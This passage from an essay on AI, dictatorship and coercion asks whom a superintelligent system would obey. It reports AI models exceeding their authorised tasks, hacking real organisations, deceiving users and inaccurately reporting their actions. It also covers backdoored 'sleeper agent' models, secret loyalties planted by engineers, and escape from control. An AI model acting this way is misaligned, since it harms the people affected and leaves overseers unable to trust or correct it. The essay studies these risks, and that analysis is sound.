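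The weapon could most plausibly protect the state from attack. Other countries can meet a demand not to invade by doing nothing, and they give up little if they weren't planning to invade anyway. The threat is also easier to believe, because a ruler who is about to lose his country and his life has much less reason to hold back. North Korea has pointed to the fates of Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi as reasons to keep its nuclear weapons.

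This safety could also protect some aggression. In 2010 North Korean artillery killed four people on a South Korean island, and the South's military response was limited. But North Korea was already making deadly attacks decades before it had nuclear weapons, so the weapons may not explain its behaviour. A more ambitious ruler could seize territory quickly and then threaten anyone who tried to take it back, as Russia does in the Estonia example. He would still need an army able to seize the territory, even if deterrence alone were enough to keep it.

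### How it could end in catastrophe anyway

Even if blackmail seldom works, states might acquire these weapons for protection or because their rulers wrongly expect it to work. If each state with such a weapon had a 0.5 per cent chance a year of using or accidentally releasing it, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would be about 22 per cent with one state and about 71 per cent with five, assuming the risks are independent. The yearly figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a risk that looks small for one government can become very large when several governments take it for decades.

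A weapon built to back up a threat could be released by accident even if nobody believes the threat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak ended because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. A contagious disease designed to kill a whole population might keep spreading after a leak.

A collapsing regime may be even harder to deter than a secure one. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that leaders who are losing a war may gamble on extreme measures to save themselves. A ruler who expects to die whatever he does may not care about saving anyone else. Most fallen dictators have not tried to destroy everyone else along with themselves. Bashar al-Assad, for example, fled to Moscow. It might therefore be worth offering safe exile even to a ruler who deserves a trial.

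The most worrying precedent is Adolf Hitler's order in March 1945, when the war was lost, to destroy Germany's remaining industry, transport and supplies so that the Allies could not use them. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked with local officials and commanders to obstruct the order. Much of what Hitler wanted to destroy survived, whereas an AI that always obeyed its ruler would have carried out the order.

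## Who would control a superintelligent system?

Both branches of the argument depend on the obedience assumption, which is that the AI does whatever its owner wants. A dictator's police robots have to arrest the people he names, his drones have to stop fighting when he tells them to, and a stolen AI scientist has to design a working weapon for North Korea. The system also has to obey the ruler whom Aschenbrenner fears, rather than the company that built it or a general who wants the ruler's job.

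Unreliable AI would hinder conquest and coercion more than repression at home. If one police robot in a thousand ignores an order, an official can send another. But an attacker trying to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons gets only one attempt. And a ruler who orders an AI to make a new disease can't safely test whether it has made what he asked for, or whether the vaccine will protect his own side.

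Copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose each of 1,000 human guards has a 1 per cent chance of turning on the ruler, independently of the others. About ten would turn, and the other 990 could stop them. If the guards were instead 1,000 robots running the same model, a 1 per cent chance of a fault that made the model turn on him would be a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 turned at once. Human guards can plot together, but they first have to find and trust one another. A ruler could protect himself by using several unrelated models, much as Saddam Hussein had rival security services watch each other, but this would require several good models instead of one.

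### How obedient is AI in late 2026?

OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI had separately disclosed that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways the company did not intend, but IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) found nothing linking those incidents to this model.

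Anthropic's models have also exceeded their instructions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's computers. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe.

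The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all these tests, the models lacked the protections against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products, so ordinary users would probably see such behaviour less often.

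Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were still pursuing the task they had been given, which is quite different from rebelling, but the same behaviour could be disastrous in an army. Drones with this tendency might attack a neighbouring country's power station because that was the quickest way to carry out an order. If they also reported their actions inaccurately, the ruler might learn of the attack only when the neighbour retaliated.

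In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing.

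METR's main reason for reassurance would not apply to a superintelligence. Better tests might provide another, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether a model that scores well on alignment tests is well behaved or has only learned to pass them.

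Nobody can therefore say with confidence whom a superintelligence would obey, if anyone. The answer changes which of the feared outcomes are possible.

| Whom the system obeys | Conquest | Total internal control | Rogue-state coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Not for long, if at all | Not by the ruler | No, though many people might still die |
| Its developer | Only if the developer cooperates | Only if the developer cooperates | Only if the developer cooperates |
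| The head of government | Possible | Most likely here | Possible |
| A faction or engineer | Possible, under new leaders | Possible, under new leaders | Possible, perhaps against the ruler's wishes |
| A foreign thief | Unlikely without a further lead | Possible with enough chips | Possible, if the thief can make it obey |

### If it obeys no one

A superintelligent system might obey no one if its training gave it unintended goals that its developers failed to notice. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that today's rare cases of misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors". Goldstein thinks the company still understates the risk.

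A ruler would need a superintelligent system to obey him until he had won a war of conquest, and indefinitely if he wanted a permanent dictatorship. The system might obey while it was weak, or while its goals happened to match his, and stop later. A regime could therefore defeat its neighbours and then lose control of the system, which would be no better for the neighbours than if the regime had kept control, and perhaps worse.

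Coercion would fail sooner than conquest, because a ruler who can't control his weapon can't guarantee that he'll hold it back if the victim gives in. The AI might refuse to build the weapon, build one that doesn't work, or cause a disaster that nobody ordered.

Veitch (2025), a legal theorist, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are just as likely as democracies to lose control of autonomous AI. Veitch compares AI to a market crash or air pollution, which even the strictest government can't keep outside its borders. The argument is mostly about law, which cannot punish a machine, and a dictator might not care about that as long as he could switch the machine off. But Veitch also argues that AI becomes harder to withdraw as a state builds it into its basic functions. A ruler who had replaced his police, tax collectors and soldiers with one system could not switch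 it off without disabling his own government.

### If it obeys its developer

A developer trains the model and usually holds its weights, so it has the first chance to decide whom the model obeys. If it keeps that control, the ruler has to win the developer's cooperation or take over the company. A developer might also use the system to seize power for itself, which would be a coup rather than the foreign conquest Aschenbrenner describes.

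American AI companies are private, and the government has both depended on them and tried to coerce them. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company comply. When it still refused, he declared it a "supply chain risk", a label usually meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were split. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed this clash among the steps that had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

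In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Goldstein notes that the department cited national security without explaining the concern. The same month, the press reported that about six of Anthropic's engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive hacking operations. The government could limit who used Anthropic's models and punish the company for refusing a contract, but it still needed the company's engineers to make full use of the models.

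Companies in China are much less able to refuse government demands. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and companies have no independent court in which to challenge such a demand. The Communist Party has committees inside large private companies, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in some of them, including ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

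The party's control over a company does not automatically give it control over the company's model. An official can order a director to hand over the weights, but he can't read a trillion numbers and tell whose instructions the model will follow. He would have to ask the people who trained the model, or find others who understand it well enough to check.

A state with no AI developer of its own is in a weaker position. If it rents a model from a foreign company, that company or its government can cut off access, as the US government did to Anthropic's foreign users. The state would therefore want its own copy of the model's weights.

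### Can a model refuse to help seize power?

Some developers try to stop their models from helping anyone, including the developers themselves, seize power illegitimately. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document used in training. One of its absolute rules forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme military, economic or political control. The constitution says that such seizures have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens, and that Claude should refuse to help, as some of those people might. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, likewise forbids helping with persecution or mass surveillance.

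If these rules worked perfectly, the ruler's army would have the same weakness as a human one. But a model can be deceived. A general might falsely tell it that a crowd of protesters was an armed uprising or that a court had approved an order, and the model might have no independent way to check. It could also wrongly refuse to defend a legitimate government.

The rules also apply only to models that a developer trains to follow them. Anthropic's constitution covers its main public models but not every model it builds for specialised use. A state that has a model's weights can retrain the model or write different rules. The Chinese government could require its developers to train models that treat every party order as legitimate. Refusals are therefore useful against an official or company boss who can use a model but can't change it, and much less useful against a government that controls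 the model's training.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes writing such limits into law for autonomous weapons. The weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders, and a court or legal panel might have an off switch. He also doubts that it is safe to entrust advanced AI entirely to either a government or a company. A democracy could adopt these ideas, but a dictator has no reason to let courts control his weapons, since those weapons protect him from the courts.

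### If it obeys the head of government

Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that the system would obey the ruler, and a dictator has some advantages in securing that obedience. He can put one person in charge of the project, give the project whatever it needs and punish anyone who builds a competing system. Joseph Stalin put Lavrenty Beria in charge of the Soviet atomic project in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

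A dictator can also stop a project faster than a democratic government can. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before what would have been the largest listing in history. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators, and he then largely disappeared from public view for about three months. If a dictator learned that his AI was dangerous, he could order every laboratory in the country to stop the same day, although he could not stop foreign ones.

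This helps only if the dictator learns about the danger in time. In 1983, Soviet engineers starting up a reactor in Lithuania discovered that inserting its control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it. The designers knew about the fault, but nobody properly warned the operators of the same type of reactor at Chernobyl. In April 1986, those operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the rods probably helped cause the surge that destroyed the reactor. An engineer who tells a dictator that his new army has a similar fault may risk prison or death as well as losing his job.

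People also ignore bad news for reasons other than fear. In January 1986 engineers at an American contractor warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven astronauts. A public commission exposed the mistake within months, but a dictatorship can hide such a failure from its own engineers for years, and they may then repeat it.

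A race makes this worse because it leaves less time for testing. In October 1960, a Soviet missile crew was rushing to launch a new rocket before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. They repaired it on the pad while it was full of fuel, and it exploded, killing more than 70 people, including the marshal in charge. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete fiercely, but Cotra reports that both slowed part of their training in 2026 to improve safety. A dictator could do the same more easily than a company with shareholders, but it is less clear whether he would if he believed a rival was about to overtake him.

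Even a well-tested system needs a way to recognise the head of government. If it obeys the man himself, it may keep obeying him when he is senile, or obey someone who imitates him convincingly. If it obeys whoever holds the office, his colleagues can take control by removing him, as Nikita Khrushchev's did in 1964. They may not even need to remove him if they control his communications. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters left Mikhail Gorbachev unable to give orders, though he was still president, by cutting the telephone lines at his holiday home in Crimea and taking his nuclear briefcase to Moscow.

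A ruler who overcame these difficulties could probably control his own country almost totally, provided he had enough robots, sensors and chips. Conquering other countries would still depend on his lead over his rivals, his factories and his rivals' nuclear weapons. A rogue state's leader with an obedient system would still have to build the weapon and make other governments believe his threats.

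### If it obeys a faction or an engineer

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still depends on the people who train and run the machines. Those people could turn on the ruler, as palace guards sometimes have. In AD 193, Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne. The engineers who maintain an automated army could stage a coup without recruiting thousands of soldiers, because they would only need to change whom the machines obey.

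A hidden loyalty of this kind is technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training at the time failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers trained it in deliberately, as a disloyal engineer would, so the result does not show how often such behaviour arises by accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate danger and rates the risk for its own models as low.

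A ruler could hire other experts to inspect the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this kind of inspection in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a model with a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model, not examine its weights or training data. This is encouraging for a ruler with full access to his own system, though one experiment with a modest model is weak evidence about a superintelligence that might be much better at hiding its goals. He would also have to trust the inspectors, who would have the skills to plant a hidden loyalty themselves.

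Dictators have often managed to use experts they did not trust. Stalin's police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev in the purges of the 1930s, and both then designed aircraft as prisoners. Korolev later led the programme that launched Sputnik. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the Soviet authorities cancelled a planned ideological campaign against physics in 1949, apparently because it would have endangered the atomic project. Stalin supposedly said that they could always shoot the physicists later.

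These cases suggest that fear and good engineering can coexist. However, a test will usually reveal whether an aircraft or an atomic bomb has been sabotaged, while an AI with a hidden loyalty might pass every test and behave differently only on the day of the coup. An automated army could also select its own targets, unlike an atomic bomb, so its engineers might be able to use it to take over the country. Stalin's physicists could not have done that by building a bomb.

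Automation could reduce the number of engineers a ruler has to fear. Goldstein reports that AI already writes 80 per cent of the code Anthropic produces. If a future project needed only twenty people, a ruler could watch them all closely and make sure no one worked alone. But each person would have more power, and fewer people would be there to notice if one was disloyal. If AI eventually did all the work, the ruler would have no engineers to fear, but nobody would understand the system well enough to warn him about it.

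Abdul Qadir Khan, who helped build Pakistan's nuclear bomb, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's government said it had not authorised the sales, though many people doubt that senior officers knew nothing about them. An engineer could similarly copy a superintelligent model and sell it without government approval, and one sale might be enough to supply a rogue state.

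If a faction takes control of the system, the feared outcomes can still follow under different leaders. Life at home may change little if the new rulers inherit the same cameras and robots. Conquest becomes less likely, at least for a while, because the new leaders first have to secure their own position, and rival factions may each control part of the army. The risk of such a coup could also delay the project. A ruler who doesn't trust his engineers may divide the work among teams that cannot talk to each other, just as rulers who fear coups keep army units from communicating. His AI would then probably improve more slowly than his rivals'.

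### If a foreign thief has it

Stealing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the thief can use the model. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. Even then, Claude should not deceive or sabotage the thief or resist retraining. This is a weak defence for today's models, because the thief can lie to the model about the theft or remove the behaviour with further training.

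Nobody knows whether retraining would work as well on a superintelligence. If the developer had made it reliably loyal to its intended users, less skilled people might struggle to change that loyalty without damaging its abilities. But if the developer had found a simple method for making such systems obey whoever is in charge, a thief might be able to use that method too. Progress in alignment could therefore make a stolen system harder or easier for the thief to control, depending on how easily others could apply the method.

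Theft alone would probably not lead to conquest, because the owner would still have its copy. The thief could catch up, but to gain a lead it would have to improve the system faster than the owner does. Aschenbrenner suggests that China might do this by being less cautious, which would also make it more likely to lose control of the system. A dictatorship does not need a lead to repress its own people, so a stolen model could be very useful to it if it had enough chips.

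A weak state that stole an AI system would have the most difficulty checking whether the system was working for it. Aschenbrenner thinks AI would give North Korea the scientific talent it lacks, but North Korea would already need talented people to do that checking.

North Korea could still use the model for work that is easy to check. If it asks the model to steal cryptocurrency, it can see whether the money arrives. If it asks for a program that shuts down a power grid, it can test the program on similar equipment first. A new disease and its vaccine are much harder to verify. Not every ruler is cautious, but a cautious one would therefore be more likely to use a stolen superintelligence for hacking and fraud than for the weapon that Aschenbrenner fears most.

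## Is the danger avoided if a democracy gets there first?

If a superintelligent system obeys whoever runs it, the obvious way to keep it from a dictator is for a democracy to build it first. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies should do this, with a lead long enough that they can use some of it to work on safety. Once they are clearly going to win, they would offer to leave China and other rivals alone and share the peaceful benefits with them, if those rivals accept rules on safety and proliferation. The democracies would then use their superiority to stop rogue states, or anyone else, from building such systems.

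He thinks having a two-year lead rather than a two-month one could decide whether developers get safety right. If an American laboratory caught its model deceiving people, a two-year lead would let it stop for six months to find out why, whereas a two-month lead would force it to choose between understanding the model and staying ahead.

Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty. He argues that any government worried enough about AI to sign one would also see that if it fell a few months behind, it might never catch up. Each side would suspect the other of planning a "breakout", a sudden sprint for superintelligence. At the tenfold speed-up he expects, three months of undetected cheating would yield as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. A country that secretly built 100 extra nuclear warheads would gain much less over a rival that already had thousands.

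His model for the later stages is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. The history fits his plan less well than he suggests. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control and eventually ended the American arsenal. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries did agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but by then the Soviet Union had caught up and each had thousands of warheads.

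Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage, which a few atomic bombs did not in 1946. But if China's nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, China could refuse too.

### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead, but he has become more worried about speed. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, acting as a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

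His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

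Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Bauschard quotes him as saying that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Chinese developers would take alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones.

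This rule allows less time than Amodei wants. If the American lead is seven months, the recent average, and Chinese developers keep up their pace, American developers can delay for a total of seven months before they lose the lead. They could stop completely for that long, or work at about 71 per cent of the Chinese pace for two years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. To get that much time, the United States would need a longer lead or China's cooperation.

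Bauschard objects that Amodei warns about AI escaping human control, then treats the same AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. The objection is only partly fair, since Amodei mentions both the risk that Chinese developers lose control of their AI and the risk that they keep it. A stronger criticism is that Amodei is too quick to infer military domination from a lead in AI models, since domination also requires factories, energy and trained forces, among other things.

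Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would therefore benefit Anthropic.

### Three ways to stage a coup with AI

A democratic lead protects people from dictatorship only if the leading country remains a democracy. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three features of the technology that would make this easier.

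A democracy's AI could be loyal only to its leader. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally could press for systems that put presidential orders above the law, and would then need no help from soldiers or officials who might refuse. Military competition might make this easier, because an army afraid of falling behind may adopt the systems before they have proper safeguards.

Davidson and colleagues are most worried about the leaders of AI projects, especially once AI has replaced most of their staff. A chief executive could tell the company's AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would then build the same loyalty into their successors, and nobody else would have to know.

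A few people could also have exclusive access to the best AI. They might use it to plan a political campaign, find compromising secrets in their opponents' email or design new weapons. They would not need an army at the start, because they could build up their power until a coup became possible.

In a forum post about their report, Davidson and colleagues add that anyone who wants to take over the world might do best to start with a coup in the country with the most advanced AI. If they are right, a longer American lead would reduce the danger from China but make a coup in the United States more tempting.

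### Does superintelligence end democracy by default?

Dickens (2026) argues more broadly in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that superintelligence would by default end liberal democracy, even if developers had solved alignment. The most powerful person today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, so others can unite against anyone who goes too far. Whoever controlled superintelligence could defeat any such alliance, so everyone else would have civil liberties only as long as the controllers allowed them.

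Suppose the Pentagon's research agency built the first such system and the head of the programme refused to hand it over. Congress could pass a law and the president could send troops, but neither would help if the system could defeat the troops. At first it probably couldn't, because a program in a data centre has no soldiers and the president could cut off its electricity. The argument becomes much stronger once the same system runs the army and the power grid.

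Democracy might survive if progress were slow and many people controlled AI at every stage, so that no new model could overpower all the copies of the previous one. A model trained to refuse illegitimate orders might also protect democracy, but only if nobody could retrain it, which would prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in its instructions.

People might also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how companies that profit from automation could spend their wealth influencing politicians and public opinion, then use that influence to become richer. Citizens could keep voting while their votes mattered less and less to decision-makers.

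### What courts, elections and rivals can do

Democracies have protections that dictatorships lack. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers got into the chamber and voted to overturn the decree. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later.

That episode supports both sides. Parliament and the court carried out their constitutional roles, and North Korea has no comparable body that could have stopped Kim Jong Un. But lawmakers could vote partly because crowds blocked the soldiers and many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. Robots that obeyed only Yoon could have sealed the building before the lawmakers arrived.

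Competition between companies is another protection. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all been within a few months of one another. If one company tried to seize power, the government could therefore call on rivals with nearly equal AI. Cotra warns that this balance could break down if AI began to improve itself very quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company today earns even 1 per cent of the world's income, so a company would have to grow a great deal before it could seize power, unless AI progress greatly reduced the growth it needed.

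Elections help only if they come in time. Leicht and Singer (*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026) think most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. If AI compressed ten years of progress into one, as Aschenbrenner expects, the four years between American presidential elections would bring 40 years' worth of progress.

His own plan would also weaken one of these protections. He expects the American government to bring the leading laboratories together in a national project, which he prefers because he trusts the constitution and the military chain of command more than he trusts a company's chief executive. That would reduce the risk of a coup by a company, but it would also leave the president with no rival laboratory to fear and give a small group the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

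So far the American government has mostly relied on AI companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 the companies' leaders signed an accord with President Trump that they called "morally binding". According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. An accord of this kind would not stop a president and a company leader who planned to misuse AI together.

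### Limits a democracy could set

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a democracy's own citizens. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but only under close oversight. He also suggests new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

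A ban on domestic surveillance is fairly easy to define, though not to enforce. Limits on weapons are harder to define, because a drone army that could defeat China could also occupy Washington. A democracy that wants military superiority has to build a force that plotters could use in a coup, and then control who commands it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies write and enforce rules against misuse, inspect their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If each of three suppliers independently had a 1 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty in its product, the chance of a coup that needed all three products having them would be one in a million. But the chance that at least one product was disloyal would rise from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, so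 the army would have to be able to defeat the third of its robots that came from any one supplier.

Hadshar similarly suggests, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, that several branches of government should have access to the best AI. A court could then use it to examine the president's claims, and Congress could use it to inspect the army's software.

These remedies spread access to AI, whereas non-proliferation restricts it. Dickens warns that wider proliferation makes a catastrophe from competition more likely. A government can partly reconcile the two aims by giving Congress and the courts access to a model without letting anyone copy the weights, but someone would still need to oversee the people who guard them.

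### Two estimates of permanent rule

Even a short dictatorship can be terrible. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people, as 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out. Estimates of how likely a small group is to rule permanently vary enormously, partly because they measure different things.

Stephen Clare, who wrote the original version of that profile, multiplied three guesses. He gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would at some point give its controller a decisive advantage, a 3 per cent chance that the first state with that advantage would be or become totalitarian, and a 1 per cent chance that this state would make its rule permanent. The result is 0.003 per cent, or about one in 30,000.

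nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in November by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson and Hadshar work, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. It comes from the author's intuition and from a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive guesses.

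| Step | Clare | nonplus |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful enough | 10% | Assumes superintelligence this century |
| AI obeys its controllers | No separate estimate | Assumed |
| A dangerous group gets control | 3%, for a totalitarian state | Part of the 23%, for any group of fewer than 25 |
| It keeps control permanently | 1% | Part of the 23% |
| Result | 0.003% | 23%, if both assumptions hold |

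The higher figure is about 7,700 times the lower one. Clare's guess about whether the technology arrives accounts for a factor of ten, and his guess about permanence for a factor of 100. The remaining factor of about eight comes from the difference between his 3 per cent and the 23 per cent. If the chance of getting both superintelligence and solved alignment were 40 per cent, the 23 per cent would fall to about 9 per cent, still thousands of times Clare's figure.

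Critics asked what justified Clare's estimate of 1 per cent. It looks low for a regime that has already defeated every rival, because AI that can copy a ruler's goals exactly and replace its own workforce removes several of the reasons why past regimes ended. Critics also asked whether a totalitarian state would need a decisive edge at the outset, and whether one could grow out of a corporation. One critic doubted Clare's expectation that other countries would have strong reasons to resist such a regime. His estimate of 10 per cent is easier to defend, because nuclear weapons may keep any country from gaining a decisive edge.

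The 23 per cent figure has the opposite weakness as a forecast of totalitarianism, because twenty people who controlled the future might rule cruelly or might leave everyone else largely free. Depending on their goodwill would still be a great loss for everyone else, but it would not be the outcome Clare was estimating.

Heads of government account for most of nonplus's 23 per cent. In one of the two likeliest scenarios, a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, an elected leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes through an AI company's leader total only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's government could see the danger and stop it.

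Racing makes an autocratic victory less likely, but it could make a partnership between a president and a company more likely. If the two were equally likely to begin with, and racing halved the first risk but doubled the second, the combined risk would rise by a quarter. Nobody knows the real effects, so even someone who accepts the estimate can't use it alone to decide whether to race.

### The Manhattan Trap

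In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They adopt the assumption of people who want to race, that superintelligence would be decisive, without trying to prove it. They also assume that governments understand the stakes and want above all to survive, and then ask what would follow.

Superintelligence would be decisive only if it arrived as a sudden leap and could defeat nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could catch up or interfere in time. But an American project that seemed likely to make such a leap and defeat deterrence would invite a preventive attack from China. China might hold back if it didn't know about the project, didn't understand it or expected to win the race itself. The United States can hardly hide enormous data centres, and Katzke and Futerman note that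 in 2024 Amodei publicly called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority".

China might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, *Foreign Policy* magazine's research division, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to manage this danger with an agreed system of sabotage.

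The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat the country that built it. Control is hardest when a system's abilities increase suddenly, and a race leaves less time to prepare. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks the system could overcome China must also take seriously the damage it could do if the United States lost control of it. They don't estimate how likely that is.

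Even if the project avoided war and loss of control, it could still end democracy at home. The people in charge would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as their country had over its enemies. Secrecy and haste would make this worse, because the public would have little say in how the project developed.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer to hold back if the other did, and would race only if it feared the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values joint restraint at 10, both countries racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Its best choice depends on how much it values racing alone and how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back.

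| Value of racing alone | When holding back is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 6 | The rival has more than a 33% chance of holding back |
| 9 | The rival has more than a 67% chance of holding back |
| 12 | Never |

Inspections can make a government more confident that its rival is holding back, and a government that takes the three dangers seriously will put a lower value on racing alone. But a ruler who wants to conquer other countries might value it at 12. Katzke and Futerman assume governments mainly seek security, so their argument works best against someone who wants to race purely for self-defence and thinks China has the same motive. Aschenbrenner, however, fears a Chinese government that seeks domination. Even in a democracy, a leader who expects to control the system personally may value winning more than the country should.

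If superintelligence is not decisive, both the danger of a preventive war and the need to race are smaller. The United States could still try to stay ahead in technology generally, as Katzke and Futerman accept, because a moderate lead helps protect countries such as Taiwan.

They also think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and that the project would be separate from the wider economy. This looks doubtful in 2026. Companies sell access to their most capable models while using those models to develop the next ones, so inspectors would have to find out what a data centre was doing as well as where it was.

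### Would slowing down give China the lead?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the usual reply to proposals like Amodei's, which is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China gets the lead and whatever power comes with it. Bauschard, who criticises the race, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

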